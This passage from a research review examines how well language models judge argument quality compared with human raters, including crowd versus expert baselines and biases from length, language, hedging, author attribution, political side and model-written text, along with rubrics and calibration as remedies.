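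The crowd workers' scores were therefore consistent, but they depended partly on which news article was summarized and not detectably on which system wrote the summary, though the dataset was meant to compare systems. A researcher who used only the crowd's ratings would conclude that both the model and the experts were far below human level.

The experts' baseline is also probably too high to be a fair standard for the model. One expert correlated with the average of the other two at 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the largest model. But unlike the model, the experts saw each other's first scores and then rated the summaries again. Their agreement (α) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds.

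The same could easily happen with arguments, given how little the students' scores for the Dagstuhl posts had to do with the experts'.

A model can also pass against a mixed panel but fail against a group within it. When people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test against the whole panel, but only one passed against each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed narrowly against Latino raters. For arguments, the obvious groups to test separately would be people on opposite sides of the issue.

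### What it could mean to exceed people

If there is no agreed correct rating of an argument's quality, it isn't obvious what a model would have to do to judge it better than people do.

One way a model can exceed human raters is by predicting a panel's verdict better than one of the panel's members does. This ability is useful, but the standard can be very low. The small RoBERTa model trained on IBM's crowd scores easily met it, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with about 0.27 for a single worker, but the model may have learned only the crowd's taste.

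This kind of test also can't reveal a model that judges better than the whole panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score on their measure by always giving the panel's majority label or, for numerical scores, its average. If most of the panel overlooks a circular argument, a model that notices it gets a lower score. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes that people and models share. They checked it on photographs with known labels, which people got right 94% of the time. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. That is reassuring for tasks where people are nearly always right, but nobody knows whether judging arguments is such a task.

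Researchers can create a test with known answers by planting flaws in arguments. They could take sound arguments, change one premise in each so that it no longer supports the conclusion, and see whether people or models detect the flaw more often. The test also needs to include the original arguments, or a model could get a perfect score by calling everything flawed. Calderon and colleagues show how to adapt their test for such cases by measuring how close each person and the model come to the known answer. They also give a reason not to rely on the average human score. If a model gets 70 in an exam and three people get 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

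Catching deliberately planted flaws more often than people do would be the most convincing evidence that a model is better at judging logic. But the test would cover only flaws that the researcher thought of and knew how to insert, which may be easier to spot than accidental ones. It also couldn't show that a model is better at judging persuasiveness, since an argument with a planted flaw may persuade just as many readers.

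A third option is to compare the model's ratings with what experts think after more reflection. Several experts would rate an argument alone, read the reasons for each other's ratings and the model's, and then rate it again. If their second ratings were closer to the model's original rating than to a typical expert's, the model would have predicted their considered view better than a typical expert did. This could work even for flaws that nobody planted. However, it could also reward a model for writing persuasive explanations. To check for this, the experts shouldn't know which reasons came from the model, and some arguments should come with equally fluent reasons for a rating that the model didn't give. If the experts moved just as far towards those ratings, their second ratings would be evidence of the model's skill at persuasion rather than its judgment.

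## What sways model ratings besides the quality of the argument

A model can agree with people as closely as people agree with each other and still give higher ratings for irrelevant features, such as an argument's length or its author's nationality. To find such effects, researchers change one feature of a text, keep the reasoning the same and check whether the rating changes. They have rarely done this with arguments, so most of the evidence comes from summaries, chatbot answers, research papers and product descriptions.

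### Why more ratings don't help

Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error but not a model's bias toward long arguments, so it can make a wrong ranking more likely. Suppose a short argument deserves 3.0 out of 5 and a long one deserves 2.8, but the model adds 0.4 points to the long one because of its length. Each rating also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The long argument then scores higher 61% of the time if the model rates each argument once, 92% of the time if 25 ratings of each are averaged, and 99.8% of the time with 100.

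If $b$ is the shared lean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random error and $k$ the number of ratings, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

For the long argument, this is 0.64 points with one rating and 0.41 with 25, and it can never fall below 0.40.

Combining ratings from several models reduces bias only if the models are biased in different directions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges that seemed to have different politics (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to score how far left or right a text was. They agreed closely, with a κ of 0.84 to 0.91, but they placed a text meant to be balanced an average of 15.5 points left of centre, with a standard deviation of only 1.6. A clearly left-wing text scored 50 points to the left and a clearly right-wing one 62 to the right. The "balanced" text may really have leaned slightly left,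 but if it didn't, averaging the judges' scores would not have revealed the error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among models added little accuracy because the models' errors weren't independent.

### Length

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared summaries and chose the longer one about 74% of the time, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. A longer summary may cover more of the article, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. Earlier research found that people prefer longer summaries too.

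*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of length separately from that of content. In 50 pairs, one answer elaborated on the other without adding new facts. Three models preferred the longer answer, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. In other pairs, the longer answer was more complete, and the same models chose it 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise completeness. Their preference for elaboration may have been partly justified, because it can make an answer clearer.

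Empty padding is a stricter test. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the padding was a fixed, harmless string of text. It caused a bias of 0.547 in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 in the much stronger MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no preference for length in any of 21 models (0.01 or less), but warns that it used only one prompt and one measure. The three studies define bias differently, so their figures aren't comparable. Strong models seem better at ignoring meaningless padding than extra text that sounds relevant.

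People also seem to favor longer arguments, since the Webis crowd gave them higher scores. To test whether models favor length more than people do, researchers can subtract each text's human score from its model score and check whether the difference grows with length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates this with simulated data, in which model scores rose 0.23 points more than human scores for every 9.5 extra words. The standard reliability checks all missed this effect. Nobody seems to have run the test on real arguments, or to have had people and models rate the same padded arguments.

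### Language and fluency

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The models had to pick the correct answer from two, one in English and one in another language. A model without a language preference should do equally well whichever language the correct answer is in. But when the question was in English, most models did better if the correct answer was in English too. When the question was in the other language, some models still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

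A model may rate a text higher partly because the text is predictable to it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and English text usually has lower perplexity than text in languages with less training data. When one of the models compared English and Chinese answers, the difference in perplexity correlated with its preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would explain 9% to 16% of the variation. Its preference for English remained after controlling for perplexity.

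The study used short factual answers, so it doesn't show how much translating an argument would lower its rating. It also has no human comparison, which would require raters equally fluent in both languages.

Models also react to dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found moderate to large differences between the traits that nearly all the tested models associated with dialect speakers and those they associated with standard German speakers. The differences matched what research has found about people's attitudes, including the belief that dialect speakers are friendlier. In about half of the comparisons, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect had a significantly larger effect than showing it text in that dialect. These are judgments of the speaker, though, and the study didn't test ratings of argument quality.

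### A confident tone

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested how GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 504 scientific papers rewritten with more or fewer hedges (such as "may" or "perhaps") and boosters (such as "clearly"). All three models gave lower scores when hedges were added to a confident version. They also gave lower scores when boosters were added to a hedged version, so they weren't just rewarding confident words. The effects were highly statistically significant, but with 504 papers even a small change in scores can be significant.

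Hedging can also change what a text claims. As the student essays about television showed, a claim that something "can" cause harm needs less evidence than a claim that it does. A model judging whether the evidence is sufficient should therefore score a hedged claim at least as high as a bold one, though a reviewer judging a paper's importance might reasonably prefer the bold one.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes job interview answers that got very low scores from two Llama models, and suggests that tentative phrases such as "I try to" were the reason. But the answers were also short and vague, so a human interviewer might have marked them down too. No experiment seems to have given people and models the same hedged and confident versions of an argument.

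### A named author

The largest experiment on sources is *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100% under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. The prompt named no source in one condition, and in the other nine it attributed the same text to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

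When the statements had no named source, average agreement was usually above 90%. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by only 2.6. No model's agreement dropped visibly on environmental topics. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by less than one point.

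Some individual ratings changed completely when the stated author changed. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person should be expected to accept the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". In these cases, the ratings seem to reflect whether the view fitted the supposed author rather than whether it was right.

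The ratings measured agreement, not argument quality, and a model could give a statement a low agreement rating but still rate it as well argued. Germani and Spitale cite older psychological research showing that people also judge messages by their source, but they didn't test people on these statements, so we can't say whether people or models are swayed more by the source.

### Political side

The evidence on whether models favour arguments from one political side is mostly indirect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models choose sides in US Supreme Court cases. Every model's choices put it to the left of the moderately conservative justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. But a model can prefer one outcome and still rate the arguments for both sides fairly.

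*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated experiments on people with language models as the participants. In one experiment, participants read arguments for and against drilling or the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill, that the original researchers had classified as strong or weak. Most of the models' ratings didn't consistently match that classification. On drilling, only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small showed some of the expected pattern, and on the DREAM Act only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. This might be due to political bias, but the models may also have judged strength by different criteria.

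A better test would use mirrored arguments, which support opposite conclusions with equally good reasoning. Liberals and conservatives often disagree about what persuades them, but a panel with equal numbers of each can balance their leans in a way that a panel of models that all lean left can't.

### Text written by models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer items described by a model. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models describe the same items. The same models then chose between the human and machine versions, shown in both orders, without being told who had written them. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, did the same for the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

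| Item and writer | People choosing the machine version | Models choosing the machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The study by Laurito and colleagues is the clearest direct comparison with people for any of these features. The gap between models and people is very large for products but only 11 to 17 points for abstracts, which are the closest to arguments. For abstracts, the researchers asked the models to match the length of the human text, because the machine versions were otherwise two to three times longer. The human figures are rough because they come from only a few assistants, who could also say they had no preference.

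The models seem to share a taste for model-written text, so switching to a judge from another developer wouldn't have removed the preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the same data to check whether models recognise and favour their own writing. For products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the preference for a model's own text was 1.9 points stronger than for other models' text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

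The models in this experiment all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also reviews newer studies, whose results are mixed. In one, which used pairs of equally good answers, eight of 20 models favoured their own text and nine were biased against it. Other studies found that models favour text from their own developer's models by 3 to 12 points. Models don't always favour machine-written text, either. For example, Qwen-72B gave GPT-2's debate speeches much lower scores than people did.

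### What persuaded the models in a legal test

Real arguments differ in many ways at once. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Suttle and Lillis, examines how models respond to them in court cases. The cases were 15 appeal court decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, chosen because the judges had disagreed. Acting as advocates, four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument for each side and decided who should win.

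Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so each would have won about half its cases if the quality of the arguments had made no difference. The more successful advocate in each pairing won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The lower figure is only about four points above what chance would produce, because with about 100 trials per pairing, the luckier of two equally good advocates would win about 54% of the time on average. In the most uneven pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

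A judge that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least affected by who the advocates were. But when given only an argument against its original decision, it reversed that decision 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Swapping the order of the two sides changed 58% of GPT-5-nano's decisions and 11% of Gemini's.

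The study's two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed with each other on only slightly more than half of the pairs. The table shows how often each graduate preferred an advocate's argument.

| Advocate | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis therefore think the models favored features that the graduates didn't, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most lawyers could still find GPT-4o the least persuasive. The tasks also differed, since the graduates compared arguments while the models decided cases.

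The study offers some clues about what those features might be. Texts that based their main argument on the purpose of the law tended to lose, and GPT-4o did this in 66% of its texts, compared with 36% for GPT-5.1. But advocates may appeal to purpose when they have no better argument, and the model that labelled the arguments matched the human label for the main argument only half the time. The number of arguments also mattered. All four Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

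Legal content also had some influence. In eight tests, an advocate that had seen a summary of the real arguments faced a copy of itself that hadn't. The informed version won 51% to 68% of the decisions in each. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself, and because the tests used just two advocates, they are weaker evidence than eight independent results. The results don't show how much of the models' preference for GPT-5.1 came from better law and how much from better presentation.

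### Do rubrics help?

A rubric specifies what a judge should look for, so irrelevant features should affect the score less. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested rubrics on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers and graded them all. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges only 0.2%.

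Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, the reliability of a single judge (ICC) hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. When they had neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. So most of the rubric's benefit came from giving judges the official answer.

That is a problem for rating arguments, which have no official answer. The essay questions are a closer comparison. The models gave all six essays on a question nearly the same score, within 4% of full marks, even with a rubric that defined 26 levels. No human graded the essays, so the study can't show whether they were equally good or the models couldn't tell them apart.

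Lin also found no preference for long answers or for answers from the judge's own model family. Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but the two models' average scores differed by less than 1% of full marks. The judge could still have favored length if Claude's answers were slightly worse and a bonus for length made up the difference. Showing that the rubric prevented a preference for length would require the same comparison without a rubric.

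### Hiding the source and controlling for length

The simplest way to keep an author's name from swaying a model's rating is to hide it. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, naming an author changed DeepSeek's ratings by 24 points on international politics, but had almost no effect for some other combinations of model and topic. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which used models to judge whether chatbots treat countries differently, found that masking the countries' names barely changed the judges' scores. A release published by the news service idw suggests asking a model to judge a text with and without its source, which shows whether hiding the source matters in a particular case.

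A text can reveal its origin even without the author's name. Laurito and colleagues found that models preferred machine-written descriptions even though they were never told which ones those were. An argument's political side is usually impossible to hide, because it is part of the conclusion.

One way to control for length is to cap it, as *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) did by limiting texts to 100 words before models judged them. But the models gave terse statements of opinion very low scores, which is reasonable if the statements gave no reasons. Another way is to change the prompt. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models given only basic instructions judged short arguments more accurately than long ones, but worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference. This result is about accuracy and doesn't show whether the models preferred long arguments.

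Researchers can also adjust the scores afterwards by estimating how many points a model gives for length and subtracting them. If longer arguments are better because they answer more objections, subtracting the whole effect of length penalises them unfairly. Subtracting only the points for length that exceed those people give is safer, but this keeps any bias people have about length.

### Calibrating to human scores

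Calibration adjusts a model's scores to match human ones, for example by adding a point to every score from a model that rates too low. This corrects scores that are too low or too high overall, but it can't correct a wrong order. In the example at the start of this section, the models' average scores were 3.0 for the short argument and 3.2 for the long one, while the deserved scores were 3.0 and 2.8. The models' scores were therefore 0.2 points too high on average. Subtracting 0.2 from both gives 2.8 and 3.0, which corrects the average but still scores the worse argument higher. Any calibration that keeps scores in the same order has this limit.

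Calibration can correct the order only if it includes the feature that caused the error. If researchers know that the models add 0.4 points for length, they can subtract 0.4 from the long argument alone and recover the right scores. They could estimate the 0.4 points from arguments that people have also rated, but only if those people don't reward length themselves. If the human raters also give long arguments an extra 0.4 points, the models will appear to need no correction.
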